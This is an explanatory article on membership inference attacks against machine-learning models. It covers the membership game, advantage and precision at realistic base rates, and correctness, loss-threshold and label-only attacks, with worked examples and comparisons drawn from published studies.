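# Membership inference from correct predictions and low loss: how much a simple threshold attack gives away

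## What does it mean to find out that a record was in the training data?

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a machine learning model's training data. The record might be a photograph, a purchase history or a row of medical measurements. The attacker already has the record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The idea predates its use against machine learning. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that someone who has a person's DNA can tell from a genetic study's published summary statistics whether that person took part. In 2017 Shokri and colleagues studied the same question for trained classifiers. By September 2021 there were more than 100 papers on the topic, which Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021) surveyed in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*. Researchers call a record in the training data a member, any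 other record a non-member, and the model under attack the target model.

How much membership matters depends on whose records the model was trained on. Suppose an HIV clinic trains a model on its own patients' records to predict kidney function from age, weight and routine blood values. An insurer has the same measurements for an applicant, in a record that mentions neither the clinic nor HIV. If the insurer can establish that the applicant's record was in the training data, it learns that the applicant was a patient of the clinic and therefore has HIV.

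Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) cite a real example in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*. The model predicts from ordinary blood tests how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer, so membership in its training data reveals that a person has cancer. They add that membership may be harmless where the training data cover a general population. A Texas hospital data set that many attack papers use as a benchmark comes close to that case, since its 67,000 records come from several facilities and were not selected by disease. Francis and Wagner (2024) observe in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* that an attacker who identifies a member of this data set learns only that the person went to a hospital, which they assume about a fifth of the population did over the four years in question.

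Researchers also care about membership inference because it can warn them that a model might leak something worse, such as the training records themselves. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the simplest meaningful privacy attack, and so the easiest way to notice that risk. Hu and colleagues cite a report in which the US standards agency NIST counts a successful attack as a breach of confidentiality. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) says that the European Union's AI Act requires developers to reduce the memorisation of sensitive data but does not explicitly address membership inference.

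Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, question how serious the threat is. They argue that an attack harms privacy only if it tells the attacker something new and leaves no room for denial. They see a dilemma for an attacker who hopes to learn a hidden attribute this way. If the training data cover only part of a population, the matching record could belong to someone else with the same known features, and if the data cover everybody, membership is no secret. The dilemma applies much less to the HIV clinic, where all members share the sensitive fact and the attacker has no further attribute to work out. Jebreel and colleagues accept that revealing membership in, say, an addiction treatment data set can violate privacy on its own. Their demand for near-certainty still applies to the clinic, though,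 and whether an attack can meet it has to be measured.

### What the attacker sees

Most of the models in question are classifiers, which assign each input a label from a fixed set. A classifier usually returns a probability for each label and predicts the label with the highest probability. Some services return only the few highest probabilities, or just the predicted label. An attacker who can send inputs and read these outputs, but cannot see the model's parameters, has black-box access, as does any user of a public prediction service.

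To use a model's output as evidence about membership, the attacker computes the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is. This requires the record's true label as well as the output. The crudest version is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 if the predicted label is correct and 1 if it is not. Developers usually train classifiers with a finer measure, cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

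Take three patients whose kidneys all work normally, and suppose that the clinic's model chooses between "normal", "reduced" and "failing":

| Patient | Normal | Reduced | Failing | 0-1 loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1 | 2.30 |

The model classifies both A and B correctly, so their 0-1 loss is the same. Cross-entropy is lower for A because the model gave A's correct label a probability near 1 but only narrowly favored B's. An attacker who sees only predicted labels can compute only the 0-1 loss, while one who sees all the probabilities can compute both.

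Training searches for parameters that make the average loss on the training records small. A model therefore tends to do better on those records than on new ones from the same source, and the difference is its generalisation gap. With the 0-1 loss, the gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on new data. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained a network on customers' purchase histories. It classified every training record correctly but only 71% of new ones, a gap of 29 percentage points. On the Texas hospital data the gap was 47 points. A model with a large gap overfits. Researchers don't agree on how large a gap counts as overfitting; Jebreel and colleagues use a deliberately permissive limit, under which a model with a gap of 10 points is still not overfitted.

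### The membership experiment

"Can the attacker tell members from non-members?" is too vague to measure. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, made it precise with a game, which a referee could run as follows:

1. Draw a training set at random from the population, and train the target model on it.
2. Flip a fair coin and keep the result from the attacker.
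3. On heads, pick one record at random from the training set. On tails, draw a fresh record from the population.
4. Hand the attacker that record with its true label, along with access to the model, the size of the training set and a description of the population the records come from.
5. Let the attacker guess "member" or "non-member". The attacker wins if "member" goes with heads or "non-member" with tails.

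The attacker in this game knows the population's full statistical distribution, which a real attacker could at best approximate. This assumption is deliberate because the game should credit the attacker only with what the model adds to that knowledge.

This is also why, on tails, the referee draws the fresh record from the whole population, whereas some earlier work excludes records in the training set. Suppose half of a shop's customers bought none of the listed products, so half of all purchase histories are blank. A training set of ten customers will contain at least one blank history in all but about one case in a thousand. If the referee drew non-members only from histories absent from the training set, a blank history would almost never turn up on tails. The attacker could call every blank history a member and be right nearly every time without querying the model. When the referee draws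 from the whole population, a blank history is as likely to turn up on tails as on heads. The same is true of every other record, so heads and tails are equally likely before the attacker looks at the model.

Under this rule, a fresh record that happens to match one in the training set still counts as a non-member, so even an ideal attacker will sometimes lose. Yeom and colleagues expect such matches to be extremely rare with real data.

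In practice, experiments take a shortcut. Yeom and colleagues, in their tests on image classifiers, randomly split the images into two equal halves, trained on one and used the other as non-members. The held-out half excludes the training images by design, but because the split is random, an image is equally likely to be in either half, and the attacker still has to use the model to tell members from non-members.

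### Scoring the attacker

Suppose that an attacker plays against one target model with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and that the guesses come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Guess: member | Guess: non-member |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 members | 900 | 100 |
| 1,000 non-members | 600 | 400 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of members that the attacker calls members, which here is 900 out of 1,000, or 0.90. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members, here 0.60. Precision is the share of records called members that are members. The attacker called 1,500 records members and was right about 900 of them, so precision is 0.60. Accuracy is the share of all guesses that are right, here 1,300 out of 2,000, or 0.65.

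An attacker who calls every record a member has a recall of 1 without having learned anything. Yeom and colleagues therefore score an attack by its membership advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Calling every record a member or guessing at random gives an advantage of 0, and an attack that makes no mistakes gives 1. The invented attacker has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

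Papers on membership inference differ in which of these numbers they report, so readers have to convert some of them to compare results. Two formulas are enough for most conversions, and both assume a test with as many members as non-members.

The first links accuracy to advantage. Since half the records are members, accuracy is the plain average of the attacker's success on members, which is recall, and on non-members, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. That average is (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2, and recall minus the false positive rate is the advantage, so

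accuracy = (1 + advantage) / 2.

In the example this gives 1.30 / 2 = 0.65, which matches the count. That accuracy is only 15 percentage points better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The other formula recovers the false positive rate when a paper gives only precision and recall. With equal numbers on both sides, precision = recall / (recall + false positive rate). Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

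false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

For the invented attacker, that is 0.90 × 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.60, which again matches the count. The conversion is useful because a precision of 0.60 is hard to judge by itself, whereas a false positive rate of 0.60 means that the attacker wrongly labels most non-members as members.

### Why the half-and-half test flatters precision

The share of members among the records that the attacker tests is the base rate. In the game it is one half, because the coin is fair. Outside the laboratory it is usually much lower. Jayaraman and colleagues give the example of a hospital in an epidemic: the members are the patients it admitted with symptoms, and the non-members are the rest of the city. They therefore replace the fair coin with one that comes up heads with an adjustable probability p. Precision then becomes

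precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate).

Recall and the false positive rate are each measured within only one of the two groups, so neither they nor the difference between them changes when the mix changes. Precision does depend on the mix. For the invented attacker, it drops from 0.60 at a base rate of one half to 0.14 at 10% and about 0.015 at 1%, where about 98 of every 100 accusations are false.

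Much better attacks also lose precision when members are rare. Francis and Wagner give the example of an attack that finds every member and wrongly flags only 5% of non-members. Its precision is 0.952 when half the records are members, but about 0.17 when 1% are. Jayaraman and colleagues describe a theoretical attack with an advantage of 0.98, which is close to perfect. With a hundred non-members for every member, the records it flags are members only about half the time.

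Researchers still use the half-and-half test because it is convenient. Francis and Wagner blame it for overstated claims across nearly the whole field, but grant that it is a sound way to compare attacks. It is a poor guide to what an attacker could do to real people. Two recent critical papers use lower base rates. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) treats 10% or less as realistic. Jebreel and colleagues also use 10%, and call an attack reliable only if its precision at that rate is at least 95%. The invented attacker's precision of 14% is far below that threshold.

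### Three ways to make the guess

The game does not specify how the attacker decides. Yeom and colleagues proposed two rules that each need only one query to the target model. The correctness attack classifies a record as a member exactly when the model predicts its label correctly. The loss-threshold attack classifies a record as a member when the model's loss on it is below a fixed threshold, which in the original version is the model's average loss on its training records. An earlier attack by Shokri and colleagues is far more laborious. The attacker first trains shadow models that imitate the target, then uses their outputs on records whose membership is known to train another classifier that guesses membership.

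## How much can be learned from whether the prediction is right?

The correctness attack only compares the predicted label with the true one. Its membership advantage is exactly the model's accuracy on its training records minus its accuracy on new ones, so it can be calculated without running the attack. Yeom and colleagues derived this result as a special case of a theorem about a more general attacker, who can use any loss with an upper limit.

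### An attacker who guesses in proportion to the loss

The loss has an upper limit, B. The attacker queries the model once, computes the loss on the record, and answers "non-member" with probability loss/B and "member" otherwise. The answer is therefore always "member" when the loss is 0 and always "non-member" when it is B.

If the loss is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, it cannot exceed 1, so B = 1. The three kidney patients then have losses of 0.04, 0.55 and 0.90, so the attacker would call the first a non-member 4% of the time, the second 55% and the third 90%.

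Tossing a coin wastes some of the information in the loss, but it makes the attack easy to analyse. The theorem is that the attacker's advantage equals the generalisation gap, measured in average loss, divided by B. The proof takes five steps:

1. By definition, the advantage is the probability that the attacker calls a member a member, minus the probability that the attacker calls a non-member a member.
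2. The attacker has only two possible answers, so each of these probabilities is 1 minus the probability of answering "non-member". The 1s cancel. The advantage is therefore the probability of answering "non-member" for a non-member, minus the probability of answering "non-member" for a member.
3. For any single record, the probability of answering "non-member" is loss/B. For a record that the referee picks at random, it is the average of loss/B over the records the referee might pick. The advantage is therefore the average of loss/B over non-members minus its average over members.
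4. B is the same for every record, so it comes outside: advantage = (average loss on non-members − average loss on members) / B.
5. In the game, non-members are fresh draws from the population and members are draws from the training set. The difference in the brackets is therefore the generalisation gap, and

advantage = generalisation gap / B.

Yeom and colleagues state the theorem for an average over all the training sets the referee might draw, but the same proof works for one particular trained model, so an experimenter can apply the result to a model whose performance is known.

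The proof requires only that the loss have an upper limit, so it holds for any type of model and any distribution of losses. A high limit weakens the attack. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but if a service never reports a probability below 0.0001, the loss can be at most 9.21. Suppose the model's average loss is 0.05 on training records and 1.00 on new ones. The advantage is then only 0.95 / 9.21, or about 0.10, even though the average loss is twenty times higher on new records.

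### What happens when the loss is only right or wrong

With the 0-1 loss, B is 1 and every loss is either 0 or 1, so the coin toss disappears and what remains is the correctness attack. The generalisation gap is now a gap in accuracy. If test accuracy means accuracy on new data, then

advantage = training accuracy − test accuracy.

The two parts of this formula are the attack's recall and its false positive rate. The attack labels a record as a member exactly when the model classifies it correctly, so its recall equals the model's training accuracy and its false positive rate equals the model's test accuracy.

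On a half-and-half test, the attack's accuracy is 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2. This gives 64.5% for the purchase-history network described earlier, which had a gap of 29 percentage points, and 73.5% for the Texas hospital model, which had a gap of 47 points.

Measurements agree closely with the formula. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, ran the correctness attack on five undefended models. For a purchase model with 99.8% training accuracy and 80.9% test accuracy, the formula gives an attack accuracy of just under 59.5%, and they measured 59.5%. The largest discrepancy was one percentage point, on a model trained on people's location check-ins.

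Papers differ on whom to credit for the correctness attack. Hu and colleagues credit Yeom and colleagues with both this attack and the loss-threshold attack, while Song and Mittal credit Leino and Fredrikson's *Stolen Memories* (2019) with the correctness attack. Both attributions are defensible. Yeom and colleagues had the mathematics first, but they mention the 0-1 loss only in passing beside their theorem, and their experiments used other attacks. According to Song and Mittal, Leino and Fredrikson observed that the rule does about as well as neural-network attacks when the target model has a large gap. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) credits Yeom and colleagues and calls the rule the gap attack. Other papers call it the naive attack or the naive baseline.

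### Comparing it with the first shadow-model attack

Since recall equals training accuracy and the false positive rate equals test accuracy, the formula for precision on a half-and-half test becomes

precision = training accuracy / (training accuracy + test accuracy).

This puts a low limit on the attack's precision. Even if a model classifies all of its training records correctly, precision is only 1 / (1 + test accuracy). If the model is right about at least half of new records, precision cannot exceed two thirds. For precision to reach 95%, the model would have to be right about only 5% of new records, and few people would deploy a model that inaccurate.

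The formula also lets us check how much an elaborate attack gains over the simple one. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) reports the training and test accuracy of nine models trained with a Google prediction service, along with the precision of a shadow-model attack on each. The paper does not include the correctness attack, so we calculated that column of the table below from the reported accuracies. The other figures come from the paper.

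| Data set | Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Precision of correctness attack (calculated) | Precision of shadow-model attack (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 2 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.502 | 0.503 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.515 | 0.517 |
| Purchase-2 | 2 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| Purchase-10 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.536 | 0.550 |
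| Purchase-20 | 20 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.561 | 0.590 |
| Purchase-50 | 50 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.591 | 0.860 |
| Purchase-100 | 100 | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.603 | 0.935 |
| Location | 30 | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.598 | 0.678 |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.564 | 0.657 |

The five purchase models all use the same shopping histories, and differ in how many types of shopper the model has to tell apart.

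The close agreement on Adult, MNIST and Purchase-2 doesn't mean much, because both attacks are barely better than guessing there. Purchase-10 and Purchase-20 are more informative. Guessing would give a precision of 0.5. On Purchase-10, the shadow-model attack beats that by 0.050 and the correctness attack by 0.036, so an attacker could get about 70% of the shadow-model attack's improvement over guessing without seeing any probabilities. On Location, the share is a little over half.

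On Purchase-100, the correctness attack's gain in precision over random guessing is only about a quarter of the shadow-model attack's. Both attacks find more than 99% of the members, so comparing their precision is fair. The advantage of seeing probabilities grows sharply between 20 and 50 classes. From Purchase-20 to Purchase-50, the precision of the correctness attack rises by 0.03 and that of the shadow-model attack by 0.27. Shokri and colleagues suggest that a model with more classes has to store more information about its training data, and that an attacker who sees a probability for each class has more signals to work with. The correctness attack uses only whether the prediction is right.

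Shokri and colleagues tested returning only a label as one of several defences against their attack. On a purchase network with 100 classes, this cut the attack's precision from 0.87 to 0.60, while recall stayed at 0.99. These figures imply a false positive rate of 0.66, the same as the network's test accuracy, as one would expect if the attack had simply relearned the correctness rule.

On the Texas data, their label-only attack had a precision of 0.67. This is slightly better than the correctness attack could have done, since a test accuracy of 0.55 limits its precision to at most 0.65. They explain that a model tends to assign misclassified members and misclassified non-members to different wrong classes. A trained attack can use this difference, but the correctness attack treats all wrong labels alike.

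### Trained attacks that fail to beat it

Song and Mittal later compared their own measurements of the correctness attack with the accuracies that earlier papers had reported for neural-network attacks on the same kinds of model. On one model trained on Texas hospital data, the correctness attack scored 64.4% and the neural-network attack 63.0%. On another, which overfitted more, the scores were 74.2% and 74.0%. The neural-network attacks were more accurate on purchase data (67.6% against 59.5%) and location data (81.1% against 68.7%).

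Rezaei (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, trained the attack on up to 80% of the target model's own training and test records, with their membership revealed, which is more help than a real attacker could expect. Rezaei tested it on image classifiers, including some for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. On the six models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet collection, the trained attack did worse than the correctness attack four times and never did better by more than 3.6 percentage points.

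The CIFAR-100 results need more caution, because the thesis's scores for the correctness attack do not match the models' accuracies. For a DenseNet model, the thesis reports a score of 72%, but the training and test accuracies of 99.98% and 82.83% imply only 59%. The trained attack scored 67% on this model, so it probably did better than the correctness attack, although the published scores show it doing worse.

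According to Rezaei, a model's confidence differs between members and non-members mainly because it is right about members more often. An AlexNet-type CIFAR-10 model had an average confidence of 85% on members and 73% on non-members. Among correctly classified images, the averages were 91% and 90%, and the trained attack was right 50.5% of the time. For this model, probabilities add almost nothing to the correctness attack. The Purchase-100 result shows that this is not true of every model, and Rezaei limits the conclusion mainly to image tasks.

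### Why a correct prediction is weak evidence

Most classifiers in use are right about most new records, and the correctness attack wrongly labels each of those records as a member. If a model's test accuracy is 95%, the attack mislabels 95% of non-members. Raising the model's test accuracy therefore raises the attack's false positive rate.

A wrong prediction can be much stronger evidence than a correct one. Google's Purchase-100 model misclassified 34.1% of new records but only 0.1% of its training records. If half of the tested records were members, 99.7% of the misclassified ones would be non-members. The attack is therefore good at ruling people out. The insurer in the HIV example wants to confirm that someone is a member, and a correct prediction would help little with that. In the same Purchase-100 test, 60% of the correctly classified records would be members. If only 10% of the tested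 records were members, that would fall to 14%.

An attacker with a finer measure, such as the loss, could reduce false alarms by calling a record a member only if its loss is extremely low, though this would miss many members. The correctness attack has no threshold to tighten. The model's accuracy on members and on non-members fixes the attack's recall and false positive rate, and the attacker cannot tell one correctly classified record from another. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) makes a similar criticism, that the attack beats random guessing on misclassified records but falls short on correctly classified ones.

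### The baseline for label-only attacks

Researchers now use the correctness attack mostly as a baseline for other attacks, especially attacks on models that return only labels. *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which concerns models that classify whole networks of connected items, uses it this way. An attack that cannot beat this baseline reveals no more than the difference between training and test accuracy does.

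Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue that an attacker who sees only the predicted label needs more than one query per record to do better than guessing that correctly classified records are members. Shokri and colleagues' result on the Texas data is a small exception, since their attack made some use of which wrong label the model chose. For larger gains, Choquette-Choo and colleagues alter the record slightly, query the model again and see whether the label changes. A record whose label stays the same under larger changes lies further from the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to another, and they expect members to lie further from it than non-members.

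The distance substitutes for confidence. In two-class logistic regression, it carries exactly the same information as the probability, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues propose that something similar holds for deep networks. They give misclassified records a distance of zero and call a record a member if its distance is above a threshold, which they tune on a shadow model. Like the correctness attack, this method labels misclassified records as non-members, but it also lets the attacker rank the correctly classified ones.

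They also describe a less demanding way to estimate how robust a label is: add random noise to the record many times and count how often the model still labels it correctly. The table gives the accuracy of their attacks, in percent, on half-and-half tests. The label-only attack measures distance to the boundary for the two image collections, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, and uses random noise with 10,000 queries for the others.

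| Data set | Correctness attack | Label-only attack with many queries | Attack that sees all probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5 | 88.0 | 88.1 |
| MNIST | 53.2 | 57.8 | 55.7 |
| Texas | 73.9 | 80.3 | 84.0 |
| Purchase | 67.1 | 87.4 | 86.1 |
| Location | 72.1 | 89.2 | 92.6 |
| Adult | 58.7 | 58.7 | 59.9 |

On the purchase data, the extra queries raise attack accuracy by 20 percentage points and recover everything the probabilities would have revealed. On Adult they add nothing. The Adult result also depends much more on the model than on the data set alone. An attack accuracy of 58.7% implies a gap of about 17 points between training and test accuracy, while Google's Adult model in Shokri and colleagues' experiments had a gap of less than one point and revealed almost nothing to the correctness attack.

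More queries make the attack stronger. On CIFAR-10 models, Choquette-Choo and colleagues beat the correctness attack by 4 points with fewer than 100 queries per record. They needed about 2,500 queries, at an estimated 25 cents per record, to match the attack that sees probabilities. Higher average accuracy doesn't make an attack reliable, though. *OSLO* (2024) notes that existing label-only attacks struggle to find many members while keeping false alarms rare.

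Choquette-Choo and colleagues also recommend using the baseline to test defences. Some defences disguise the probabilities but leave every predicted label unchanged, so they cannot affect the correctness attack. If an attack that uses the probabilities does much worse than the correctness attack, the defence has probably only hidden the signal.

However, the baseline does not measure everything a model leaks. In another experiment, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and copies of them shifted by a few pixels. With shifts of up to five pixels, test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7% and the gap between training and test accuracy shrank, which weakens the correctness attack. But an attack that queried the model with shifted copies of each image became more accurate, because the model had learned to recognise the copies too.

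## How does a low loss give a member away?

Unlike the correctness attack, the loss-threshold attack measures how wrong a prediction is. It works because training a model on a record usually lowers the loss on that record more than on other records from the same population.

### What training does to a record's loss

The effect is easiest to see in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a label. The simplest regression model predicts the average of its training values for everybody. Suppose four patients need 20, 30, 30 and 40 milligrams of a drug per week, and a fifth needs 50. A model trained on the first four predicts 30 for the fifth patient, an error of 20. A model trained on all five predicts 34, an error of 16.

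*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) analyses this effect for linear regression in general. Adding a record to the training data multiplies the model's error on it by 1 minus the record's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a record influences the model's prediction for that record. In the example the leverage is 1/5, so the error falls from 20 to 16, and the squared error, the usual loss in regression, falls from 400 to 256. If the data are Gaussian, the expected fall in loss is largest for records that combine unusual features with a value that is hard to predict, and it roughly halves when the training set doubles.

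Deep networks have no such exact formula, but training also reduces the loss more on the records it uses than on others. Hu and colleagues point out that these networks have enough capacity to memorise information about their training data, and that training typically goes over the same records tens or hundreds of times. Each pass adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on those records, and the loss on other records falls only as far as the adjustment carries over to them.

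Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, plotted the losses of an image classifier on members and non-members. Most records in both groups had a low loss, and the two distributions overlapped heavily in that range. The distributions differed mainly at high losses, where non-members dominated. Dodd and colleagues infer that training had lowered the loss of some members that would otherwise have had a high one. In support, they found that the members most vulnerable to a stronger attack had a low loss under the target model but a high loss under models trained without them. They expect that training on a record lowers its loss little when the training data contains many near-duplicates of it, since the model would fit the record anyway.

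A high loss is therefore good evidence that a record is a non-member, but a low loss is weaker evidence that it is a member. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues noticed the same asymmetry in *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) when they attacked simple two-class models.

A low loss removes all doubt about membership only in an extreme case, such as a regression model with more parameters than training records, which can fit every record exactly. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) note in *Parameters or Privacy* that an attacker who knows the loss can then call every record with a loss of 0 a member.

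### Where two bell curves cross

Yeom and colleagues first worked out the threshold for regression, where the error is the true value minus the predicted one. They assume that errors follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on zero, with a spread (standard deviation) of σ_S for members and σ_D for the population. If the model overfits, σ_D is larger than σ_S.

The attacker knows how the model's errors are distributed for members and for non-members. They query the model once, compute the error and check which distribution's curve is higher at that value. Members and non-members are equally likely in the game, so the group with the higher curve is the likelier source. Tan and colleagues prove that picking the likelier source gives the largest membership advantage possible with the same information.

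The members' curve is narrower, so it is higher near zero and lower far from zero. The attacker should therefore call a record a member if the size of its error is below the point where the curves cross. That point follows in three steps:

1. At an error of e, the height of the members' curve is exp(−e² / 2σ_S²) / (σ_S√(2π)). The population's curve has the same formula with σ_D in place of σ_S.
2. Setting the two heights equal, cancelling √(2π) and taking logarithms gives ln(σ_D/σ_S) = (e²/2) × (1/σ_S² − 1/σ_D²).
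3. Let r stand for the ratio σ_D/σ_S. Solving for e gives

crossing point = σ_D × √(2 ln r / (r² − 1)).

The attack's recall is the share of members whose error is smaller than this, and its false positive rate is the same share for the population. For a Gaussian, the share of values within x standard deviations of the centre is erf(x/√2), where erf is a standard function called the error function. Dividing the crossing point by σ_S gives x for members, and dividing it by σ_D gives x for the population. Subtracting the false positive rate from the recall then gives

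advantage = erf(r × √(ln r / (r² − 1))) − erf(√(ln r / (r² − 1))).

The attacker's advantage depends only on the ratio of the two spreads, r. Suppose a model's dose predictions have a spread of 5 milligrams on members and 10 on the population, so r = 2. The crossing point is 10 × √(2 × 0.693 / 3), or 6.8 milligrams, which is 1.36 times the members' spread and 0.68 times the population's. About 83% of members and 50% of non-members have an error smaller than that. The advantage is 0.32, so the attacker guesses right 66% of the time.

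Developers often publish only one of the two spreads. Yeom and colleagues suggest that an attacker who knows only σ_S should assume that the model hardly overfits. As r approaches 1, the crossing point approaches σ_S, so the attacker uses σ_S as the threshold. In the dose example, this threshold lowers recall to 68% and the false positive rate to 38%. The advantage is 0.30, so knowing σ_D would have added very little.

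This simpler rule is the original loss-threshold attack. If the loss is the squared error, the average training loss L_S equals σ_S², so an error is smaller than σ_S exactly when its square is smaller than L_S.

The table shows what the formulas give for other ratios:

| σ_D/σ_S | Best threshold, as a multiple of σ_S | Recall | False positive rate | Advantage | Advantage if the threshold is σ_S |
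|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 1.21 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 2.16 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Under the Gaussian assumption, a threshold of σ_S always finds 68% of members, because 68% of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre. The advantage therefore cannot exceed 0.68, however badly the model overfits. This limit does not apply to an attacker who knows both spreads.

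### Regression models and decision trees

Real errors are not exactly Gaussian, so Yeom and colleagues tested the formulas on three data sets:

- Eyedata has 120 samples of rat eye tissue, each with 200 gene-expression inputs.
- IWPC has 4,819 patients who took the blood thinner warfarin. The model predicts the square root of the weekly dose from demographic, medical and genetic information.
- The Netflix data cover 2,416 users who rated one particular film. The model predicts that rating from which of 17,769 other films each user had rated.

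They trained two kinds of model on these data, ridge regression and decision trees. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and a decision tree predicts a number by applying a series of tests to the record. To estimate σ_S, they measured a model's error on its own training records. To estimate σ_D, they left out one record at a time, trained on the rest and measured the error on the record left out. They then split each data set at random into 75% training and 25% test records, trained a model, attacked it, and averaged the results over 100 such splits.

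The measured advantage agreed with the formula when the attacker knew both spreads. When the attacker knew only σ_S, the attack did much better than the formula predicts, and sometimes better than the attack that used both spreads. In theory it should not beat that attack, because the crossing point is the best possible threshold.

Yeom and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the distribution of the training errors, which has a much higher peak at zero than a bell curve does. The peak was especially sharp for an overfitted decision tree with spreads of 0.39 and 0.95. Their chart of its training errors would have to be almost ten times as high to fit the bar at zero.

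An invented case with the same two spreads shows why the lower threshold works better when training errors peak at zero. Suppose the tree reproduces 85% of its training records exactly, the errors on the other 15% are Gaussian with an overall training spread of 0.39, and the errors on new records are also Gaussian. The crossing-point formula gives a threshold of 0.57, with a recall of 0.91, a false positive rate of 0.45 and an advantage of 0.46. Lowering the threshold to σ_S, or 0.39, barely reduces recall, because most members have no error. The false positive rate falls to 0.32 and the advantage rises to 0.58. If all the training errors had been Gaussian, the lower threshold would have given an advantage of only 0.36.

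### From squared error to cross-entropy

To attack classifiers, Yeom and colleagues kept the rule but replaced the squared error with cross-entropy. The attacker calls a record a member if its cross-entropy is below L_S, which is now the average cross-entropy on the training records. They reasoned that the same approach might work because cross-entropy, like the squared error, is continuous and never negative. They tested this but did not prove a new theorem for it.

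Cross-entropy loss is far from Gaussian. It cannot fall below 0, and a well-fitted classifier's loss is close to 0 on most training records but can be very large on a few. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) describes a more elaborate attack that does rely on Gaussian distributions. The paper reports that this attack performs poorly with the probability p of the true label or with ln(p), and better with ln(p / (1 − p)), which is approximately Gaussian.

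The lopsided shape of the loss distribution can help the simple attack. Suppose 99 training records each have a loss of 0.01 and one has a loss of 5. The average loss, which serves as the threshold, is 0.06, so 99% of members fall below it, compared with 68% under the Gaussian assumption. However, the extra recall is useful only if most non-members have a loss above 0.06.

Later theory gives some support for using one threshold for every record. Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that training produces random parameters, and that those with a low total loss on the training data are much more likely. Under this assumption, the best attack compares a record's loss with a value typical of models not trained on that record. If this value were the same for all records, a single threshold would be optimal. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) also derives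 a constant threshold, as an approximation under certain assumptions. Neither result shows that L_S is the right constant.

Sablayrolles and colleagues also concluded that an attacker who can compute the loss gains nothing from seeing the model's parameters. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) show in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that this conclusion does not hold for models trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. The best possible attack on these models needs the parameters.

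### The same rule as a confidence threshold

Since cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the true label's probability, a record's loss is below L_S exactly when

p > exp(−L_S).

If the average training loss L_S is 0.05, the attacker counts a record as a member when the model gives the record's true label a probability above 0.951. If L_S is 0.5, a probability above 0.607 is enough. These thresholds equal exp(−L_S), which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the true labels of its training records. The attacker is therefore checking whether the model does better on this record than on a typical member.

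Hu and colleagues describe a different attack, the confidence attack, which compares the model's highest probability with a threshold, whichever label it belongs to. This attack doesn't require the true label, but it also classifies a record as a member when the model is confidently wrong about it. The loss-threshold attack classifies such a record as a non-member, because the model gives the true label little probability and the loss is therefore high.

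When L_S is below ln 2, or about 0.693, the loss-threshold attack is stricter than the correctness attack. The proof is short:

1. If L_S < ln 2, then exp(−L_S) > 1/2.
2. The attack calls a record a member only if p > exp(−L_S), so p > 1/2.
3. The probabilities of all labels add up to 1, so the other labels share less than 1/2 between them, and none of them can be as high as p.
4. The true label therefore has the highest probability, and the model predicts it correctly.

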